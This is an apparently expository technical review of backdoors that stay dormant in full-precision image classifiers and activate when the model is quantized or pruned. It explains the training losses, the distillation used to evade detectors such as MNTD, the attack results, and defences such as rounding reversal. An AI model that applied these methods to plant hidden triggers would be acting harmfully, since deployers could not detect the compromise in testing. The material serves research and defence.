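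Independent errors of random sign produce a typical change of $\frac{s}{\sqrt{12}}\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If all $n$ gradients have the same size, the worst case is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one. That is about 17 times for 100 weights and 118 times for the 4,608 weights of a 3 by 3 filter with 512 input channels. The gap is smaller in practice because real gradients differ in size, but it explains how an attack can work on a fine 8-bit grid, where each error is tiny but there are a great many of them.

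The formula is an approximation because it leaves out how the gradients change as the weights move. Alizadeh and colleagues tested it by adding noise the size of 4-bit rounding errors to all the weights of a ResNet-18. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual change in loss.

The signs of the rounding errors affect the loss even in a network without a backdoor. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, illustrate this with two interacting weights, whose errors $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ increase the loss in proportion to $\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2$. Two errors of equal size increase the loss three times as much if they have the same sign as if they have opposite signs.

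They then quantized only the first layer of a clean ResNet-18 to 4 bits and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. Rounding to the nearest value gave 52.29%. Rounding every weight up gave 0.10%, as did rounding every weight down, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They also rounded the weights randomly 100 times, with each weight more likely to go to the nearer grid point. These trials averaged 52.06%, and the best reached 63.06%. Random rounding can also move a weight by almost a full step, and its errors are only somewhat smaller on average than those from rounding everything up. That difference is far too small to explain a fall from 52% to 0.10%, so most of the loss came from rounding every weight in the same direction.

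A backdoor is a more precise result than a collapse in accuracy, because it has to send images with a trigger to one class without changing how other images are classified. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* that very small changes to a network's weights can also create a backdoor. They took clean ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on images with and without a trigger. After each update, they pulled back any weight that had moved more than a fixed distance from its original value.

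| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, limit 0.005 | Attack success, limit 0.002 | Attack success, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.48% | 87.27% | 18.11% | 90.62% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.34% | 90.43% | 36.78% | 99.42% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.27% | 91.95% | 75.39% | 99.92% |

The limit of 0.005 was between 0.22% and 0.27% of the largest weight in each network. Half an 8-bit step is 0.39% of the largest weight in its layer, so the changes were roughly as large as those from 8-bit rounding. This comparison is approximate because layers with smaller weights have smaller rounding steps. The deeper networks were easier to backdoor at the tighter limit, as expected if the effect comes from adding up many small changes.

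An attacker who relies on the victim's converter can't directly choose the direction of every weight change, as Garg and colleagues could, because the converter moves each weight to the nearest grid point. The attacker has to place each weight so that the nearest grid point lies in the direction that helps activate the backdoor.

### Why the attacker has to train for it

If rounding errors often aligned in ways useful to an attacker, the attacker would only need to make a network fragile before it was quantized. Hong and colleagues tested several easy methods of this kind before building their own attack.

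In 40 runs, the random noise described earlier never reduced AlexNet's accuracy by more than 13%. The attack it was modelled on, which targets overall accuracy, reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 22.3% at 8 bits. Changes with the same average and spread therefore did far less harm when they had no particular direction.

The 40 AlexNets with ordinary backdoors didn't produce the effect either, since their backdoors were already active at full precision. Coarser rounding sometimes weakened such backdoors. In Hong and colleagues' fuller results for CIFAR-10, 4-bit quantization cut the success rate from 98.5% to 12.2% on AlexNet and from 98.3% to 34.9% on ResNet18, though the rate on VGG16 was still 88.3%. Ordinary backdoors are thus less durable at 4 bits than Pandey and Ye's figures suggest. Large, unaligned rounding errors are more likely to damage a trained response to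 a trigger than to create one.

Hong and colleagues also tried two ways of training networks to be sensitive to weight changes in general. The first increased the trace of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of the table's diagonal entries, and it measures how sharply the loss curves as individual weights change. The second was label smoothing, which trains a network towards softened labels instead of complete certainty. This makes its predictions less confident and so, in principle, easier to change. They tested both methods on AlexNet and measured the loss of overall accuracy, not the success of a backdoor.

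| Training of the AlexNet | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Larger Hessian trace | 82.6% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 65.9% | 26.1% |
| Label smoothing | 84.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Attack on accuracy through simulated quantization | 81.2% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% | 32.7% |

Neither method had any real effect at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the network with the larger Hessian trace did even worse than the one from the actual attack.

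The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, accounts for this pattern. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the second derivatives increase the expected loss by half the variance of the errors multiplied by the Hessian's trace. The trace therefore measures sensitivity to unaligned errors, which have to be large to matter. A 4-bit step is about 18 times as long as an 8-bit step, and the variance grows with the square of the step length, so the same trace gives an increase roughly 330 times as large at 4 bits.

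These tests measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. But ruining a classifier's accuracy should be easier than planting a backdoor, because any wrong answer will do. A method that can't ruin accuracy at 8 bits is unlikely to produce one chosen answer for marked images while leaving the answers for other images unchanged.

QuRA's malicious converter aligns the rounding errors without training. In a simpler first version, Chen and colleagues chose whether to round each weight in a ResNet-18 up or down so that each layer's output stayed close to the original on clean images but moved as far as possible from it on images with a white square. This produced a large gap between the accuracy on clean and marked images at 4 bits, and a much smaller one at 8 bits.

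The attacks from 2021 avoided this limit, with near-perfect results at 8 bits, probably because the attacker controlled training. Such an attacker can align the rounding errors and also teach the later layers to respond to the shift they cause. A dishonest converter has to work with the weights of a finished network, which was not trained to react to small shifts.

### Do the weights look suspicious?

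An attacker could in theory exploit the scale factor by planting a few very large weights, which would coarsen the grid for a whole layer. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared a clean ResNet18 with one attacked to lose accuracy and one with a dormant backdoor. In all three, the weights averaged 0.00035, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ranged from −0.63 to 1.19.

This rules out outliers as the explanation, but a plot of all the weights is too coarse to show the arrangement in the example above, where every weight lies suspiciously close to the midpoint between two grid points. To look for something similar in a real network, a defender would have to divide the weights in each layer by the scale factor and examine the fractional parts.

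The Hessian trace is also a poor warning sign. Hong and colleagues made ten networks with each attack and measured each network's trace ten times, using 200 random training images each time. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Dormant backdoor | Attack on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,096 ± 63 | 1,123 ± 170 | 1,597 ± 168 |
| VGG16 | 6,922 ± 265 | 3,427 ± 1,536 | 113,918 ± 59,188 |
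| ResNet18 | 124 ± 5 | 907 ± 961 | 12,451 ± 13,623 |
| MobileNetV2 | 844 ± 90 | 1,381 ± 451 | 3,070 ± 1,301 |

The backdoor left the trace almost unchanged in AlexNet, halved it in VGG16 and raised it in the other two. On ResNet18, the average trace increased sevenfold, but the spread was larger than the average. The trace also varies so much between clean networks (from 124 to 6,922) that a defender would need a clean network of the same type for comparison. The attack on overall accuracy is easier to spot, at least outside AlexNet. A backdoor needs the network to be sensitive only to one particular combination of weight changes, and only when the trigger is present, so a measure of average sensitivity on clean images can easily miss it.

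### Reversing the rounding

The experiments so far show that aligned errors could carry a backdoor and that unaligned ones don't. To test whether an actual backdoor depends on the direction of rounding, Li and colleagues kept the full-precision weights fixed and changed only how some of them were rounded. They used the attack by Ma and colleagues on three separately trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. They reversed the rounding direction for up to 10% of the weights, choosing those with the largest rounding errors in one version of the test and those with the smallest in the other.

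Reversing the rounding direction of the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors brought the attack success rate close to zero at 8 bits, with little harm to clean accuracy. Reversing those with the smallest errors was less effective. Within a layer, each reversal moves the quantized weight by exactly one step, whatever its original error, so a larger change to the weights can't explain the difference. The weights with the largest errors therefore mattered more to the backdoor.

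The example suggests that an attacker who wants a weight to contribute as much as possible to the hidden shift will give it a rounding error of nearly half a step in the useful direction. Rounding such a weight the other way removes its contribution and adds a similar one in the opposite direction. A weight close to a grid point contributes almost nothing to the shift, so the direction of its small error may be accidental.

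At 4 bits, reversing the largest rounding errors also suppressed the backdoor, but the results fluctuated and clean accuracy sometimes fell sharply. General damage to the network may therefore explain some of the drop in attack success, so the 8-bit result is stronger evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested an optimiser that pushes all the weights towards rounding in the opposite direction, most strongly those with large rounding errors, without trying to protect accuracy. At 4 bits, attack success fell from 96.74% to 5.73%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.31% to 51.47%. At 8 bits, attack success fell from 99.11% to 1.41% and clean accuracy only from 85.16% to 83.17%, according to their supplementary results. Their defence, EFRAP, reverses rounding more selectively.

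The dependence on rounding direction results from how the attacker trained the network. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 so that its backdoor would work both under normal rounding and when every weight is rounded the opposite way. At 8 bits, the attack success rate was 100% with normal rounding and 98.57% with every weight reversed, compared with 0.84% at full precision. Clean accuracy stayed above 92% throughout.

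Adding a second neuron with the opposite weights, 50 at −0.051 and 50 at +0.049, can make the example work under reversed rounding too. Normal rounding turns these weights into −0.1 and 0, so the trigger gives an output of −5.0, below the threshold of 2.5. Reversed rounding turns them into 0 and +0.1, and the output is +5.0. The second neuron therefore detects the trigger under reversed rounding, while the first detects it under normal rounding. At full precision, their outputs are only 0.1 and −0.1, so neither reaches the threshold.

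The same training worked less well at 4 bits. With the rounding completely reversed, the backdoor still succeeded 99.88% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 41.36%. Accuracy fell because rounding a weight the wrong way always leaves an error of at least half a step, and steps are large at 4 bits.

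## How did the first attack train two behaviours into one network?

Tian and colleagues wrote the attacker's four conditions as a single training loss and let the usual gradient updates find weights that satisfy them, because aligning thousands of rounding errors by hand would be impractical. They described the method in a preprint in April 2021 and in a journal version in 2022. For the journal version, they repeated the main quantization experiment more times, which changed several averages and makes it easier to see how the attack fails.

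### A loss with four terms

The total loss has one part for the full-precision model $f$ and one for its quantized copy $\hat{f}$:

$$L = L_f + \alpha L_{\hat{f}}$$

$$L_f = (1-\beta)\,\ell(f(x), y) + \beta\,\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), y)$$

$$L_{\hat{f}} = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(\hat{f}(x), y) + \gamma\,\ell(\hat{f}(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), t)$$

As before, $x$ is a clean image with true label $y$, $x_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the same image with the trigger, and $t$ is the target class. The function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label the attacker wants. It is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. For the quantization attack, Tian and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$, so all four terms have equal weight.

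Suppose the image shows a ship and the target class is "airplane". Partway through training, the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Image | Label the attacker wants | Probability of that label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | clean | ship | 95% | 0.05 |
| Full-precision | with trigger | ship | 60% | 0.51 |
| Quantized | clean | ship | 90% | 0.11 |
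| Quantized | with trigger | airplane | 30% | 1.20 |

With a weight of one half on each term, the total is 0.94. Most of it comes from the last row, so the next update will mainly adjust the network to raise the probability that the quantized copy assigns to "airplane" for the marked ship.

The table has two networks, but the attacker trains only one set of weights. Each training step goes as follows:

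1. The program rounds the current weights to the 8-bit grid and converts them back to floating-point numbers. The network with these rounded weights is $\hat{f}$.
2. It runs clean and marked images through both $f$ and $\hat{f}$ and adds up the four losses.
3. It computes the gradient of the total. For the two terms that involve $\hat{f}$, it uses the straight-through estimator to get past the rounding.
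4. It updates the full-precision weights and discards $\hat{f}$. The next step starts with a fresh copy.

The second and fourth rows of the table set different target labels for the same image in two almost identical networks. If rounding had no effect, the best compromise would be to give "ship" and "airplane" a probability of 50% each. Each of the two terms would then be 0.69 and, weighted by one half, they would together add 0.69 to the total loss. Training can get below that figure only if rounding changes the network's output, so it favours network weights whose rounding errors add up when the trigger is present.

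The neuron with 100 weights shows how training can meet both demands. Its weights ended up at +0.051 and −0.049, each just above the midpoint between two grid values. The terms for the quantized copy can push a weight over such a midpoint. After that, moving the weight within the same rounding interval doesn't change the quantized copy, so the full-precision terms can pull the weight back towards the midpoint until the full-precision neuron barely responds to the trigger. Real training is less orderly because thousands of neurons change at once.

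The full-precision terms are essential because an ordinary backdoor, which usually survives 8-bit rounding, already satisfies the two quantized terms. Without the full-precision terms, the attack is much easier to detect. In the journal version, Tian and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the quantized terms alone, and the detector MNTD separated the full-precision models from clean ones with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With all four terms, the score was 0.74.

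### Why the simulation rounds only the weights

During training, the simulated copy has rounded weights, but the values that pass between its layers stay in floating point. This keeps the training independent of the deployer's calibration images. It also saves a lot of time, because the weights change at every step, and simulating the full conversion would require collecting activations and searching for suitable ranges again each time.

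The drawback is that the attacker trains against a simplified version of the victim's converter. The real converter also rounds the activations, and the loss doesn't account for the errors this adds. The calibration set can therefore still affect the finished backdoor even though training ignores it, and success rates fell when the calibration images looked very different from the training images.

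### Copying the outputs of a clean model

A full-precision model with an inactive backdoor can still differ from a normal network in ways a detector could notice. Tian and colleagues therefore developed a second version of the attack, which they call distilled. Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. They call the version with ordinary labels the standard attack.

The attacker first trains a clean model, $f_c$, on the same task. Its outputs then replace the correct labels in the full-precision part of the loss:

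$$L_f = (1-\beta)\,\ell(f(x), f_c(x)) + \beta\,\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), f_c(x_{\mathrm{tr}}))$$

An ordinary label gives only the class of an image, such as "cat". The clean model gives a probability for each class, which might be 90% for cat, 8% for dog and 2% for everything else. A network that learns to match all of these probabilities will resemble the clean model in its confidence as well as its predicted classes. The clean model has never learned the trigger, so its outputs are also normal for images that contain it.

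To make the match closer, the program also alters the pixels of each training image in small steps that widen the gap between the outputs of $f$ and $f_c$. It adds these altered images to the loss, with and without the trigger, and again uses the clean model's outputs as the labels. The part of the loss for the quantized copy stays the same.

Distillation also recovered most of the accuracy lost in the standard attack. On CIFAR-10, clean VGG-16 networks averaged 92.9% at full precision, those with the standard attack averaged 90.4%, and those with the distilled attack averaged 92.6%. A buyer who knew VGG-16's usual accuracy might have questioned the standard attack's 2.5-point drop, but would hardly notice a drop of 0.3 points.

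### What the attack achieved

Tian and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. GTSRB has 39,208 training images and 12,630 test images of traffic signs in 43 classes. They resized these images to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a white square. They converted the trained networks with PyTorch's tool for phone processors, which quantized every layer's weights and activations, and they calibrated the activations with 1,000 random training images.

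For each combination of network and dataset, the preprint reports five complete training runs, each with a different target class. The journal version raised the number of runs to ten for the distilled quantization attack because the results varied so much, and it added medians. Both versions give the same five-run figures for the standard attack. The table gives average attack success rates after quantization, with standard deviations.

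| Dataset and network | Standard attack, both versions | Distilled attack, preprint | Distilled attack, journal | Journal median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 89.7 ± 29.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1 ± 1.3% | 80.0 ± 37.2% | 88.4 ± 27.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 98.4 ± 2.6% | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 88.1 ± 19.8% | 87.3 ± 17.7% | 97.9% |
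| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 96.6 ± 6.5% | 73.9 ± 31.9% | 82.7 ± 26.9% | 99.7% |

The attack met the other three conditions well in every setting. In the journal version's distilled attack, the full-precision models' average accuracy on clean images was at most 0.9 percentage points below that of clean networks. Their accuracy on marked images was at most 1.5 points below their accuracy on clean ones, so a tester who knew the trigger would have seen almost no effect from it. Quantization lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

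### Failed runs

The backdoor worked on 80% of marked images on average, but the medians suggest that most runs produced a nearly perfect backdoor and a few produced hardly any.

VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case. The journal version reports an average of 89.7% and a standard deviation of 29.9%, exactly what nine runs at 99.7% and one at zero would give. The quantized networks' accuracy on marked images fits the same explanation. The median was 10.2%, about what a working backdoor leaves, since a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. The average was 18.3%, as it would be if one of the ten networks still labelled about 91% of marked images correctly, so the attacker apparently trained a harmless network in that run.

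The preprint's result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also looks like one failure, this time among five runs. Four runs at 98.6% and one at 5.6% would give the reported 80.0 ± 37.2%. The journal version's results for VGG-16 and MobileNet on GTSRB don't fit a single complete failure. One complete failure among ten otherwise near-perfect runs would give an average of about 90% and a standard deviation of about 30%. The reported averages are lower and the spreads are smaller, so some of the backdoors probably worked on only part of the images.

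Five runs are too few to measure how often a run fails. If one run in ten fails, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time, so the preprint's 99.7 ± 0.2% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 doesn't rule out occasional failures. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. Each run also had a different target class, and some classes may be harder to attack than others.

Tian and colleagues attribute the instability to quantization itself. The straight-through estimator gives only approximate gradients, and an 8-bit network differs so little from the original that the attacker has little to exploit. Distillation adds the requirement that the full-precision model imitate a clean one, and sometimes training can't meet all the requirements at once. The table supports this, since the standard attack averaged at least 96.6% in every setting and the large failures appeared only with the distilled attack.

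The reported figures don't show at what point a run fails. Training may get stuck near the fifty-fifty compromise, with the correct label slightly ahead. The network would then label marked images correctly both before and after quantization, as the failed VGG-16 seems to have done. Or the backdoor may work in the simulation but disappear in the real conversion, which also rounds the activations. The simulated copy's success rate at the end of each run would show which happened.

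An occasional failure mostly means extra work for the attacker, who can quantize each finished network, test it with the trigger and release only one that works. Tian and colleagues advise repeating the attack and keeping the best result. They also note that an attacker can train both the standard and the distilled version and choose between them. The instability matters more as a sign that joint training is delicate. Ma and colleagues tried a similar loss, found that its terms conflicted, and switched to training in two stages.

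### Simulating quantization only in the later layers

The results in the table already include a partial remedy. For ResNet-18 and MobileNet, Tian and colleagues got better results by rounding only the later layers during training, even though a deployer normally quantizes every layer. They rounded ResNet-18 from the fourth and last group of blocks onwards, and MobileNet from the fifth block onwards. VGG-16 didn't need the change, so they rounded all of its layers.

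The preprint and the journal version report the same numbers for this comparison. It uses the standard attack, and the final conversion quantized the whole network in every case.

| Dataset and network | Attack success, all layers rounded in training | Attack success, only later layers rounded in training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.3 ± 46.6% | 99.1 ± 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 79.0 ± 39.1% | 98.4 ± 2.6% |
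| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 48.8 ± 44.5% | 96.6 ± 6.5% |

The 42.3% for ResNet-18 is again an average of runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Two runs at about 99% and three at about 4% would give the same average and standard deviation. With only the later layers rounded, all the runs must have come close to 100%.

One likely reason a less faithful simulation works better is that a change to an early layer alters the input to every later layer, in both the full-precision model and the quantized copy. If the attacker also tries to place the early weights precisely, the later layers have to adapt to inputs that keep shifting. When the early layers are the same in both copies, training only has to create the difference near the end of the network, where earlier layers have already turned the pixels into more useful features. The attacker gives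 up little, because the last group of blocks holds about three-quarters of ResNet-18's weights.

The deployer's converter still rounds the early layers, which the attacker hasn't prepared for rounding. Their rounding errors are therefore ordinary and unaligned, and such errors do little harm at 8 bits. That would explain why the backdoor survives them.

The remedy is only partial because the distilled attack used the same selection of layers and still failed in some runs. The 80.0% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the 73.9% for MobileNet on GTSRB both come from networks trained this way.

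### Removing filters instead of rounding weights

For the pruning attack, $\hat{f}$ is a copy of the network without some of its filters. Tian and colleagues removed the filters whose weights had the smallest total absolute value. Removing whole filters changes the network much more than rounding does, so the attacker has more freedom to make the two networks behave differently. For example, a few small filters could suppress the backdoor until pruning removes them. The attacker also no longer needs the straight-through estimator.

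The attacker must predict how much the deployer's automatic tool will remove from each layer, which is difficult because the amount depends on the network. The attacker therefore runs the tool on a clean network at the expected overall pruning rate and trains the backdoored network with the resulting layer rates. If the tool then chooses very different rates for the backdoored network, the attacker retrains with the new rates and repeats this until the two sets of rates match. One round was usually enough, but the standard attack on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 needed more, and repeating the process raised its success rate from 73.1% to 98.2%.

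Tian and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 here and say this gives priority to ordinary accuracy. But in the printed formula, $\gamma$ multiplies the term for marked images, so either the formula or the explanation has the weights reversed.

The preprint and the journal version give the same results for the distilled attack at a known overall rate of 0.3, each from five runs.

| Network | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB |
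|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.5 ± 8.3% | 92.8 ± 6.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.8 ± 1.5% | 99.4 ± 0.3% |
| MobileNet | 91.0 ± 8.9% | 99.2 ± 0.2% |

The spread is far smaller than for quantization, as expected if the attacker has more freedom. However, pruning reduced accuracy more. VGG-16 lost about 4 points on CIFAR-10, and the other networks lost up to 2.3.

An attacker who knows only that the pruning rate will be between 0.3 and 0.5 can train with three pruned copies of the network at every step, one at each end of the range and one at a random rate in between. The resulting backdoors succeeded more than 89% of the time across the range, except in VGG-16 on GTSRB, where the backdoor succeeded only 65% of the time at a rate of 0.3. Backdoors trained only for a rate of 0.3 often weakened quickly at other rates.

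*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) described pruning-activated backdoors in networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The pruning sets the smallest individual weights to zero instead of removing whole filters. It zeroes a set of tiny weights first and leaves the pathways for ordinary classes intact until very little of the network remains.

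## Can one model hide a backdoor for several bit widths?

Tian and colleagues prepared each network for one format, 8-bit integers. A deployer who needs a smaller file may choose 6 or 4 bits instead, and an attacker who supplies only the full-precision model can't control that choice. Hong and colleagues therefore trained each network to misbehave at several bit widths. They tested the backdoor version of this attack on eight combinations of network and dataset. In seven, the same model had a working backdoor at both 8 and 4 bits, and in the eighth the backdoor worked only at 4 bits.

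### A loss with several quantized copies

The attacker starts with an ordinary network, which Hong and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The attacker then retrains it for another 50 epochs with a malicious loss. In the notation of the previous section, the loss is:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{i \in B} \left[\alpha\,\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), y) + \beta\,\ell(\hat{f}_i(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), t)\right]$$

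$B$ is the set of bit widths the attacker wants to cover (8, 7, 6 and 5 in an example from Hong and colleagues), and $\hat{f}_i$ is the network quantized to $i$ bits. The first term keeps the full-precision model accurate on clean images. Inside the sum, the term with $\alpha$ keeps the full-precision model correct on marked images, and the term with $\beta$ trains each quantized copy to assign marked images to the target class. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms.

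Each training step works as in Tian and colleagues' attack, except that with the example set the program makes four rounded copies of the network instead of one. All four come from the same full-precision weights, which the program updates once per step.

Quantization-aware training normally moves a model's weights to positions where rounding does little harm. The attacker instead uses it to move them to positions where rounding causes the intended error, by training the quantized copies to give marked images the wrong label.

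Tian and colleagues' loss had a fourth term, which kept the quantized copy accurate on clean images. The loss above has no such term and relies instead on the fact that rounding normally barely changes a network's accuracy.

### One weight on five grids

A weight that rounds up on one grid may round down on another, so it isn't obvious that one set of weights can hide a backdoor for several bit widths. The weight of 0.233 from the first section, in a layer whose largest weight is 0.635, is an example. The table also includes a second weight, 0.238, which is one 8-bit step larger.

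| Bits | Step | 0.233 becomes | Error | 0.238 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0050 | 0.2350 | +0.0020 | 0.2400 | +0.0020 |
| 7 | 0.0101 | 0.2318 | −0.0012 | 0.2419 | +0.0039 |
| 6 | 0.0205 | 0.2253 | −0.0077 | 0.2458 | +0.0078 |
| 5 | 0.0423 | 0.2540 | +0.0210 | 0.2540 | +0.0160 |
| 4 | 0.0907 | 0.2721 | +0.0391 | 0.2721 | +0.0341 |

Suppose the backdoor works only if this weight rounds up. A value of 0.233 rounds up at 8, 5 and 4 bits but not at 7 or 6, while 0.238 rounds up at all five bit widths.

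Such positions are less common than those that work for a single grid, but not rare. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step, so about half of the positions that round up on one grid also round up on the next. Around one position in sixteen therefore rounds up at all four widths from 8 to 5 bits, and a weight is usually within half a 5-bit step of such a position. The attacker needs only enough weights at these positions for the rounding errors to add up.

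### Three kinds of damage

Hong and colleagues used the same framework for two other aims besides backdoors.

One attack ruins the quantized model altogether. The program trains the quantized copies towards a cross-entropy of 5 on ordinary images, or a probability of about 0.7% for the correct label. About 20 epochs of retraining were enough. A ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 scored 93.2% at full precision and 10.0% at every width from 8 bits down to 4, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The deployer's first accuracy test would reveal this sabotage.

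The other aim was a narrower error that needs no trigger. Applying the harmful term only to images of one class made an 8-bit ResNet18 misclassify every test image of that class, while it still classified 92.4% of the others correctly. In ten attempts to target a single image with VGG16, each with a different image and a randomly chosen wrong label, the 8-bit network gave the chosen label every time. Its average accuracy on the test set was 85.6% both before and after quantization, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. However, the attacker has to know in advance which image the device will process.

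A backdoor combines the advantages of these attacks. It barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and the attacker can use it on any image by adding the trigger.

### Backdoor results at 8 and 4 bits

The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 by 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 by 8 for Tiny ImageNet. Each cell below gives the clean accuracy and then the attack success rate that Hong and colleagues report.

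| Dataset and network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 83.5%, 9.6% | 82.4%, 95.9% | 76.7%, 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 85.7%, 29.3% | 85.7%, 30.8% | 81.6%, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.3%, 11.3% | 91.4%, 99.2% | 88.6%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.3%, 9.2% | 91.2%, 96.6% | 79.8%, 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 40.6%, 0.5% | 40.1%, 96.0% | 34.0%, 96.2% |
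| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 42.1%, 0.4% | 39.9%, 99.4% | 34.5%, 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 55.8%, 22.1% | 53.7%, 94.2% | 49.1%, 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 41.5%, 0.4% | 40.5%, 96.8% | 14.8%, 97.1% |

The success rates appear to include images that already belong to the target class, which would make the baseline about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Against that baseline, the backdoor was fully or almost fully dormant in six of the eight full-precision models. The other two, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, assigned roughly a fifth of the images with the trigger from other classes to the target class before quantization, enough that a tester who knew the trigger would have noticed.

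Hong and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the attack causes no loss of accuracy. Conversion to 8 bits lowered the compromised networks' accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, while their clean counterparts lost at most 0.7 points and usually nothing measurable. Tian and colleagues kept the drop to 0.4 points, perhaps because their loss function included the term for clean images in the quantized copy. VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the one network whose backdoor failed to activate at 8 bits, was also the only compromised network that lost no accuracy. Some of the shift that activates the backdoor probably also affects how the network classifies clean images.

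At 4 bits, however, all eight compromised networks were more accurate than clean networks of the same type. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the compromised network reached 79.8% and the clean one 66.8%. For ResNet18, the figures were 88.6% and 84.7%. Ordinary 4-bit rounding lowers accuracy a lot, and training with simulated rounding seems to have reduced the drop, even though the loss function has no term for this purpose. A deployer who compared several downloaded networks by their 4-bit accuracy might therefore prefer the malicious one.

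Hong and colleagues tested the accuracy attack at every width from 8 bits to 4, but they report backdoor results only for 8 and 4. The backdoor seems likely to work at 7, 6 and 5 bits too, particularly if the training simulated those widths.

The 4-bit results would be more surprising if the training used the example set, because the training would then never have simulated a 4-bit grid. Placing a weight so that it rounds up at 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits does little to determine which way it rounds at 4. The backdoor might then depend more on the size of the 4-bit rounding errors than on their direction. If training hides the backdoor behind a delicate balance of weights, almost any sufficiently coarse rounding could upset that balance.

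### The failure on VGG16

The VGG16 for CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 29.3% at full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits, so the attack failed at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues leave out this failure when they summarise their CIFAR-10 results, quoting the 4-bit range of 96% to 100%.

The loss offers a partial explanation. The term that keeps the full-precision model correct on marked images is inside the sum, so with four bit widths the program counts it four times, but counts the 8-bit copy's term only once. If training can't find weights that make the 8-bit copy behave differently from the full-precision model, the best compromise between those terms, with $\alpha = \beta$, gives the target class a probability of 20%. Most marked images would then keep their correct label in both versions, much as they did in this network. With Tian and colleagues' weighting, the probability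 would be 50%.

But the imbalance can't be the whole reason. In a separate test on ResNet18, Hong's group cut $\beta$ to a tenth of $\alpha$, which favours the correct label far more strongly, and the 8-bit backdoor still succeeded 85.9% of the time. VGG16 is also vulnerable to 8-bit attacks. The same method reached a 99.4% success rate on it with Tiny ImageNet, and Tian and colleagues' standard attack averaged 99.8% on their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10.

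The poor VGG16 result may have been a bad run. Tian and colleagues' repeated experiments occasionally failed completely, and Hong and colleagues give one figure for each backdoor setting, without measuring how much it would vary if they trained the network again. Ma and colleagues argue that Hong's method is probably as unstable as Tian's because its loss is similar, but they didn't rerun the attack and were presenting a competing method. Yang and colleagues, who had no attack of their own to promote, also consider Ma's method more stable. An attacker who tests each network before releasing it could discard this VGG16 and try again.

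### Why fewer bits help the attacker

Coarser rounding produces larger errors for the attacker to exploit. A 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit one, so the attacker can get the same shift from far fewer weights, or a much larger shift from the same number of weights.

In a test that varied $\beta$, Hong's group fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with progressively less weight on the quantized copies.

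| $\beta$ | Attack success, 32 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Attack success, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 9.0% | 89.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 28.3% | 85.9% | 100% |

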